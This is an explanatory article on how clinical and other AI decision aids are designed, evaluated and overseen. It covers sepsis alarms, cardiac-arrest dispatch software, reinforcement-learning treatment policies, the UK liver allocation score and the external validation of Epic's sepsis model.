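# Decision aids for life-and-death decisions: how AI tools are designed, tested before use and overseen

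## What decision aids are and how their errors are counted

A decision aid is software that gives a person a score, an alarm, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use most of the aids that researchers have measured, but emergency dispatchers, pilots and military officers also use them. When the decision is about treatment, rescue or the use of force, a mistake by the software or the person can lead to someone's death.

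The standard hospital example is the sepsis alarm. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes. Similar alarms warn of deterioration from other causes. In emergency-call triage, software analyses a caller's words and warns the dispatcher of a likely cardiac arrest. In organ allocation, a score helps to rank patients on the waiting list, often by how likely they are to die without a transplant, and a transplant team decides whether to accept an organ. Treatment advice increasingly comes from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read free-form records and write recommendations. A cockpit collision-warning system tells the pilot to climb or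 descend when another aircraft comes too close. Target-nomination software searches surveillance data for people or sites that a force might attack, and an officer approves or rejects them.

### Aids and systems that act alone

A decision aid leaves the final choice to a person, whereas an automated system makes that choice itself. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* calls a decision "automated" only if the algorithm determines the choice, which excludes software that only informs a decision or carries it out afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes a similar distinction based on when staff review the output. With a "human in the loop", a staff member reviews the output and decides what to do with it, as with a decision aid. With a "human on the loop", the tool acts first and staff check on it later. A hospital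 can also run the same model silently, logging its outputs without showing them to anyone who treats patients. Whether a sepsis model is a decision aid therefore depends on how the hospital has set it up and can't be determined from the code alone.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes partially automated systems that make medical decisions themselves and require human input only in certain cases. Such a system is a decision aid in the cases it refers to a person and an automated decision-maker in the rest.

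Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer even for ordinary tools, because most such software gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. The criticism has some merit, since a nurse with two minutes to respond to a red banner on the screen formally makes the final decision but may in practice have very little say in it. The formal definition is still useful because it settles who has the power to stop the action, but it doesn't establish that the person had a realistic chance to use it.

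Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop a system. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that oversight requires more than a clinician's presence. The clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

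### From data to outcome

An aid can save a life only through a chain of events: data go in, the software produces an output, a person interprets it, that person acts or does not, and the result affects the patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, trace a similar five-stage path and collect evidence of errors at every stage. They chose their literature by hand, so their review shows that these errors occur but gives little idea of how often.

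Errors in the data can start with the instruments. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss dangerously low levels more often in Black patients, and any model that uses those readings takes in the error. Timing causes a different problem. Sokol and colleagues point out that developers often treat a blood result as available as soon as a nurse draws the sample, when the laboratory reports it later. The model then performs well on old records by using information it could not have had at the bedside.

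At the next link, the output itself can be wrong, and most standard accuracy measures apply there. The person who receives the output can also misjudge it, whether it is right or wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without enough checking. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, advice from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

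A trial at Copenhagen's emergency service shows a clear case of under-reliance. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that estimated, second by second, whether a caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a set level, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) and missed the other 22 despite it. Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

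I would be wrong to read this as proof that alerts do nothing, though.

The trial could hardly have shown a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so recognition would have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had acted on every alert.

In the same trial, recognising an arrest did not always lead to action. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised 93.1% of the arrests but began instructions for chest compressions in only 64.8%, partly because some callers could not get to the patient. In other settings, the obstacle is capacity. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that an aid that finds more cases can still worsen care if the extra referrals overwhelm specialists and lengthen everyone's wait.

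The last link is between action and patient outcome. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers judged an LLM's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, reviewers found that a risk already present had been fully dealt with. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. Someone who had counted only the harmful recommendations, or only the averted risks, would have expected a difference.

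An alarm's benefit can shrink quickly over the steps from detection to treatment. In a hypothetical example, if an alarm catches 80% of septic patients, staff act on 70% of those alarms, and the action comes early enough to help half the time, then 28 of every 100 septic patients benefit (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28). Staff would have spotted some of those 28 anyway.

### Counting alarms and misses

Suppose an aid screens 1,000 patients in an emergency unit, 200 of whom have sepsis. That share, 20%, is the base rate. The aid alerts a nurse whenever a patient's score reaches the alarm threshold. It flags 160 of the patients with sepsis (true alarms) and fails to flag the other 40 (misses). Of the 800 patients without sepsis, it flags 80 (false alarms) and leaves 720 unflagged.

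Three measures come straight from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the aid flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 720 of 800, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real cases: 160 of 240, or 67%.

Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the condition and specificity among those who don't, but nobody at the bedside knows yet which group a patient is in. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) therefore regard positive predictive value (PPV) as more clinically relevant, because it gives the probability that a patient has the condition once the alarm has sounded, which is the situation the nurse is in.

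PPV also depends heavily on the base rate. Move the same aid to a general ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and keep its sensitivity and specificity exactly as they were:

| Per 1,000 patients | Emergency unit, base rate 20% | General ward, base rate 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms | 160 | 8 |
| Misses | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Correctly unflagged | 720 | 891 |
| All alarms | 240 | 107 |
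| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 67% | 7% |

Two alarms in three were real in the emergency unit. On the ward it is about one in thirteen. The software has not got any worse; there are simply far more healthy patients for it to be wrong about. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

To get back to a PPV of 67% on the ward without losing sensitivity, the aid could raise only 4 false alarms among 990 patients, a specificity of about 99.6%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the aid classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. It is 89.9% on the ward, while an aid that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

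The base rate affects PPV in real tools too. In Copenhagen, 1,110 of the 169,049 calls that the software processed were confirmed cardiac arrests, a base rate of 0.7%. Sensitivity was 85.0% and specificity 97.4%, yet PPV was only 17.8%, or between four and five false alarms for every true one. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, as their worked example. Among 894 women, 434 had cancer. With a threshold of 10% risk, ADNEX flagged 414 of those women and 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. Its specificity was only 64%, far below the Copenhagen software's, but its PPV was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer.

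An aid with a low PPV can still be worth using. Copenhagen dispatchers relying on their own judgement had a PPV of 55.8%, but their sensitivity over all calls was 77.5%, lower than the software's. (The trial's figure of 90.5% is higher because it covers only arrests that the software had also caught, which were presumably easier to recognise.) Blomberg and colleagues estimate that heeding every alert would have identified 54 more arrests, but would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, a rise of 2.7%. Many services might accept that ratio, but they would hardly do so if each false alarm led to surgery.

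### Ranking and calibration

A model's sensitivity and specificity are measured at a particular threshold, and moving that threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. Among the sepsis models that Gao and colleagues review, one had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, while another had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. Their developers tested them on different patients, so the figures do not show which model better distinguishes septic patients from the rest.

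The usual measure of that ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. In the invented emergency unit, pairing each of the 200 septic patients with each of the 800 others gives 160,000 pairs. If the septic patient has the higher score in 136,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

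AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division destroys calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the condition. The original ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91 in those 894 women but still underestimated their risk, with 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

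Good calibration is not enough either. A model that assigned a 20% risk to every patient in the invented emergency unit would be perfectly calibrated there but would not help clinicians choose whom to treat.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust AUROC when cases are rare. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* calls it insufficient on its own because it does not convey PPV, and recommends adding the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC is not misleading, because it is only a measure of ranking, and object that the precision–recall curve ignores patients who were correctly left unflagged. The two sides differ little in practice, since neither thinks that a high AUROC shows an aid to be useful.

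### What validation has to answer

Van Calster and colleagues go further and say that good ranking and calibration together cannot justify using a model in practice, because neither measure accounts for the harm caused by a false alarm or a miss. Both measures also assess only the model's output, not the later steps in the chain from data to outcome. Validating a decision aid therefore means answering four questions.

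1. Is the output accurate here? Results from one hospital may not hold in another, as outside researchers found when they tested a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic.
2. Do people use it well? The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.
3. Do outcomes improve? Answering this takes a comparison of what happens to people with and without the aid.
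4. Does this last? Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model in use across the US Veterans Health Administration whose PPV fell, and whose false alarms multiplied, in the years after its introduction.

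## What a decision aid predicts and what it shows the user

Developers have to decide what an aid should predict and what the user will see before anyone can measure its accuracy. Even a very accurate aid may not help the user if it predicts the wrong thing or presents its prediction poorly.

### Labels and leakage

For most aids, developers choose a recorded event as the target, or label, and the software learns which patterns in past records tend to go with it. But hospitals record what staff noticed and did, which may differ from what the next doctor needs to know.

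When a child is seriously injured, the trauma team wants to know whether the child needs blood, but the record shows only whether the child received it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, point out that doctors often transfuse patients unnecessarily and that other patients bleed to death before they get any blood. A model trained to predict "received blood" would learn to repeat the unnecessary transfusions and would classify patients who died waiting as not needing blood. For their own experiment on trauma decisions, Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians independently judge the need for blood from each chart, and dropped four cases on which the two disagreed. Expert review gives a better label, but it is slow, and dropping disputed cases makes the rest look more clear-cut than real practice.

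Sepsis labels have a similar problem. The standard research definition requires organ damage together with a suspected infection, and researchers have to infer the suspicion from what doctors ordered. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 900,000 intensive-care patients as free of sepsis because staff had given them no antibiotics or had taken no sample to test for infection. This is a reasonable way to estimate how common sepsis is, but when used as a training label, it marks any septic patient whom staff overlooked as free of sepsis. If a model flagged such a patient, the alert would count as a false alarm, even though alerts matter most when staff have missed the sepsis.

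The clinician's suspicion can also get into the inputs. This is a form of leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer that the tool would not have, or that would add nothing, at the moment of decision. One example of leakage is a laboratory result that enters the data before the laboratory has reported it. A less obvious example is an antibiotic order, which the first version of Epic's sepsis model used as an input. The order is in the record when the software calculates the score, but the doctor placed it because she already suspected an infection, so an alarm based on it tells her little.

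Suppose that 100 patients on a ward have sepsis and doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 60 of them. A model that relies heavily on these orders flags all 60, plus 12 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 72% overall, but 30% among the 40 patients whose sepsis nobody had yet suspected.

### Predicting risk and recommending treatment

A risk score estimates what will happen to a patient under the care that such patients usually get. A treatment recommendation depends on what would happen under each available option, but a patient's record shows the result of only the option they received. The patients at highest risk also aren't necessarily the ones treatment would help most. A patient with a 90% risk of death may be beyond help, while another with a 20% risk may have a problem that one drug would fix.

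A model trained on old records can easily get the effect of a treatment wrong. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic example of sicker patients, who receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often. A model that ignores severity may therefore estimate that the treatment causes death. Severity is a confounder, something that influences both the decision and the outcome. Developers can adjust for the confounders in their data, but they cannot use a statistical test to find out whether they have recorded them all. If a doctor gave more fluid because a patient looked grey and clammy, and nobody recorded that, the model cannot adjust for it.

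The best-known attempt to learn from medical records how to treat patients is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski's group published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The group used reinforcement learning, a method for learning which sequence of choices yields the most reward in the long run. A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and a reward.

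The AI Clinician's records are divided into four-hour steps. At each step the software assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are clusters of patients with similar measurements. Each state has 25 possible actions. Gottesman and colleagues, who set up the same problem, get 25 by combining five dose levels of fluid, including none, with five of vasopressor. The reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. An algorithm called policy iteration then finds the action with the best expected result in each state. A full set of these choices is called a policy. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, describes the same steps.

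Designers must choose which outcome to reward the software for. Critics suggested rewarding it when a patient's blood pressure is healthy, which would give it feedback within hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such short-term readings have sometimes reduced long-term survival.

### Judging an untried policy from old records

On average, the AI Clinician's policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. Its developers had never tried the policy on patients, so they had to estimate from old records how patients would have fared under it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

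The usual method, importance sampling, looks for patients whose actual treatment happened to match the new policy and gives them extra weight. For each patient:

weight = product, over all time steps, of (probability that the new policy picks the treatment given) ÷ (probability that clinicians pick it)

If the new policy always recommends one action, the top of that fraction is 1 when the doctor did the same thing and 0 otherwise. One mismatch anywhere in the stay makes the product zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time at each of 13 steps, only about 1% of patients (0.7^13) match at every step, and each of them counts for about 100 people. A few chance deaths or recoveries among them could change the result substantially.

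Gottesman and colleagues found that this happens with real sepsis records. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, only 25 on average had any weight in the evaluation of the learned policy. Those patients had unusually short stays, at 3.7 steps compared with an average of 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

One of their estimates made a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors look better than all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy had needed neither, and they were healthier to begin with. A different method, which simulates patients using a model built from the same records, gave the learned policy a value so high that it implied no deaths.

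When critics raised the "never treat" result against the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues answered that their policy could not be benefiting from the same bias, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That is a fair answer to the charge that the software simply favours leaving patients alone. It doesn't deal with the small number of matching patients, and they agree that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem". (Komorowski himself was one of Gottesman's co-authors.)

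In 2.5 million simulated patient stays, the death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The match is close, but the simulated patients got the treatments that doctors usually choose. It is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for treatments that doctors rarely choose, which is where a new policy would make a difference.

Software that learns from patient records can also overrate treatments that doctors rarely gave. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive care and many had died, so the software rated the almost untried alternative as better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar warning from 2019 that rare actions can have high but noisy estimated values. Komorowski's group guarded against this by restricting the AI Clinician to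 treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. Still, in 237 of its 750 patient states, nearly a third, no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

The way patients are grouped into states can change the advice. Gottesman and colleagues ran the same algorithm on the same data five times with 100 states, changing only the random starting point of the grouping. The later runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. The AI Clinician uses more states, so its stability may differ, but a doctor would want to know about the 26% figure before changing a dose.

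A good average score can hide worse results for some patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent sepsis model, which finds similar past patients and compares estimated death rates for 12 treatment plans. On the records of 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' on a scale that combines survival with changes in illness. Among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. The lower score in this group could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients probably isn't. Sivaraman and colleagues also used importance sampling, so all of these figures have the weaknesses described above.

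Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Old records can help identify which treatments deserve a trial, especially where doctors already differ, but they are a poor basis for treating patients with an untried policy.

### Values inside the target: the UK liver score

When several people need the same liver, there is no neutral target for a decision aid to predict, whereas with sepsis everyone at least agrees that the patient should survive.

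In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. It covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of all donor livers. When one becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults on the national waiting list, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and doctors decide whether to go ahead.

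The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three ways to rank patients for a liver transplant. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit, which the scheme uses, favours those who would gain the most extra life from a transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that when planners simulated the options, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the population.

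But the score measures benefit over only five years. A 60-year-old might live one year without a transplant and ten with it, while a 30-year-old might live three years without one and forty with it. The younger patient would gain 37 years over a lifetime and the older one nine, but in the first five years the younger patient would gain only two years and the older one four, so the older patient would rank higher.

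Patient groups objected to this in April 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement with six other organisations, argues that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood.) The statement also cites a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score predicted more benefit for older patients, even some too well to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients in urgent need. The score does not include quality of life, although some patients described years on the list in which they could not work or sleep.

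The defence of the scheme is that it did what its planners intended. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. The patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting, that the scheme never aimed to equalise waiting times, and that the planners lacked longer-term data when they chose the five-year limit. These are good points, but comparing the years before and after 2018 can't separate the effect of the score from that of sharing livers nationally. Fewer deaths overall also don't answer the complaint about who has to wait, because a scheme can save more lives and still treat younger patients unfairly.

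A formal review has since agreed with the critics on several points. In its September 2025 response to the draft report, PSC Support welcomed recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to move to a needs-based score that includes quality of life, and to let patients appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's official page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the benefit score, so the new score had apparently not yet replaced it.

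### Triage when experts disagree

The liver score has one answer to a moral question built into its formula. In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tries to make the answer adjustable. It deals with triage, where medics short of staff and supplies must decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics may disagree about the right choice.

*When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) is by Kitware, a software contractor that received $11.5 million to build LLM-based decision-makers that match a particular person's priorities. The software rates each possible action on a set of attributes, then makes a recommendation with reasons that a medic can challenge.

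*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a test set for this kind of software. It covers six decision-making attributes, which its developers drew from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) lists them as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Moral desert concerns whether a casualty's own conduct should affect their place in the queue. Each scenario offers answers that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. The model passes if it picks the answer that matches the level it was told to adopt.

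A pass therefore shows that someone can steer the model, but not that it put the right casualty first. It also leaves open whether the medic, the commander or the army's medical service should choose the settings. Matching the aid to a medic's priorities makes it less likely to flag bad decisions that result from those priorities. Still, people can question a visible setting more easily than a five-year limit inside a formula.

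### What appears on the screen

The same model can give its user very different things to work with:

| Form of output | Example for possible sepsis | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare information | Six hours of blood pressure readings, with abnormal values highlighted | What they mean and what to do |
| Score | "Sepsis risk: 18%" | Whether 18% is high enough to act on |
| Alarm | A pop-up when the risk passes a threshold | Whether it is real, and what to do |
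| Recommendation | "Start a vasopressor" | Whether the advice suits this patient |
| Explanation | "Risk is high because blood pressure is falling" | Whether the reason is sound |
| LLM critique | A comment that the doctor's plan leaves out a blood test | Whether the objection matters |

These forms often appear together, and an explanation usually comes with a score or a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues report that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether explanations make people more or less likely to follow bad advice. Only a critique requires the doctor to commit to a plan first, as with AI Consult, the LLM tool in the Kenyan clinics.

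Doctors tend to ask for clear advice. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington, 17 wanted to see a recommended treatment and 15 wanted a probability. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. One physician they interviewed said that a label of "medium risk" would leave him wondering whether the system recommended the treatment.

They then tested whether recommendations add anything to well-presented information. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) from six US health systems, most of them still in training, each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. In each case they decided whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery. A voice read out the findings for about 90 seconds, and participants then had another 30 seconds to finish.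 Everyone did three cases unaided, three with a display that organised the findings as they came in, and six with the same display plus recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and made three of every 12 recommendations wrong.

After they excluded one participant who had technical problems, 816 decisions remained. The table gives the odds of a correct decision, where 1.0 means no difference:

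| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information and recommendations vs no aid | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone vs no aid | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations vs information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Unaided participants got about 56% of decisions right, compared with 64% to 68% when they had both information and recommendations. Neither form of support slowed them down. The difference between the two forms in the last row could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that recommendations work and information doesn't.

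The timing of the recommendations makes the result harder to interpret. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants visibly switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times, but the overall gain was at least 30 extra correct answers. Some of the rest of the gain may have come from people who waited for the advice before answering, and some may be luck. The aid would face the same difficulty in a real emergency, because it would have to give advice based on incomplete findings or wait until the team had already made up its mind.

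Sivaraman and colleagues compared three ways of presenting treatment advice to 228 critical care physicians, using six difficult sepsis cases. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. Physicians made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without any advice. None of the three formats was clearly better or worse than no advice.

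Showing a single recommendation worked well even though the recommendation was often poor. Physicians who always followed it would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Many instead picked a treatment close to the recommended one, and did so more often when the recommendation was bad. A few wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient, whereas some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions. Only seven participants mentioned thinking harder, so it is still a guess that this explains why the single recommendation worked well.

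## Testing accuracy at a new site before the tool is switched on

A hospital that buys a decision aid usually gets accuracy figures from the developer, who measured them on other hospitals' patients. Even if the developer measured them correctly, those figures can be wrong for the new site, where patients may be sicker or staff may order tests at different times. The hospital can check the tool's accuracy on its own patients before any nurse sees an alarm, first by running the tool on old records and then by running it on live data with the output hidden.

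### From held-out records to silent running

Developers first test a model on some of their own records that they held back from training. They might train it on 80% of patients and measure its accuracy on the other 20%, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training cases. The two sets must not share patients. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting studies of prediction models, calls this internal validation because both sets come from the same population.

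Held-out records have the same faults as the training records. If billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis, or if an antibiotic order shows that clinicians already suspected it, the model will score well on both sets and the developer may never notice the problem.

External validation means testing the tool on people or places the developer did not use to build it. It can show that accuracy depended on the original hospitals' patients or habits, but a good result at one new hospital doesn't guarantee one at the next. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Researchers who compared nine hospitals suggest that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

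A hospital therefore needs to repeat the test on its own patients, which is called local validation. It can estimate from old records how many alarms a given threshold would have raised, but those records may include blood results that the laboratory had not yet reported when the tool would have made its prediction.

Silent running removes that problem, because the software has to work with live data as they arrive. It also prevents the alarms from affecting the outcome data. Once staff can see the alarms, they may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. An alarm can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Silent running can't show whether staff will respond to the alarms, or whether patients will be better off if they do.

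### Version 1 of the Epic model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. By 2021, 170 customers were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, and they ran hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

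In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and got an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the septic ones, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. Flagging as many stays at random would have caught about 18% of the septic ones, with a PPV of 7%, so the model was better than chance, but not by much.

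Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients whom the model missed. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic argued the model would probably have identified these patients in time. The company also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first.

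The objection about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more septic patients than the two-thirds it already missed, and its AUROC would have stayed the same. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, but the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

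Much of the gap between the two AUROCs arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of Medicare. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers its definition imprecise and of little clinical use. He objects mainly that Epic trained its model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, although clinicians miss some cases.

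A later study at the same hospital measured how much this mattered. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospital stays and calculated version 1's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
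| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when organs are under strain). In 85% of septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, version 1 ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may be because the model had less data early in a stay. The 0.87 was arithmetically correct, so a sales sheet could have quoted it despite the drop.

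### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees where version 1 used a single weighted formula, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. To compare the sites, they chose whatever threshold caught 60% of the septic patients at each:

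| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1. When the researchers scored the same patients with version 1, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Comparing the versions on the same patients is a fairer measure of the improvement than comparing Michigan's new AUROC of 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021, because those two studies defined sepsis differently.

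The threshold row shows that a hospital can't simply copy its neighbour's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its septic patients. Retraining probably explains part of the difference, because it in effect gave each site its own model. The two sites with the weakest results were also large referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and sepsis often begins later in the stay.

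The last row of the table needs the most careful reading. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count (a routine laboratory test) is available, because the early scores are too erratic. Wong and colleagues therefore left out everyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory it falls to about 54%. Staff may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but the software would not have helped with them.

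To test whether version 2 could identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it, Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90, much higher than the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues had found for version 1. Among the septic patients the model caught, its alarm came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. However, an order is only a proxy for suspicion, and a doctor may have been worried for some time before placing it.

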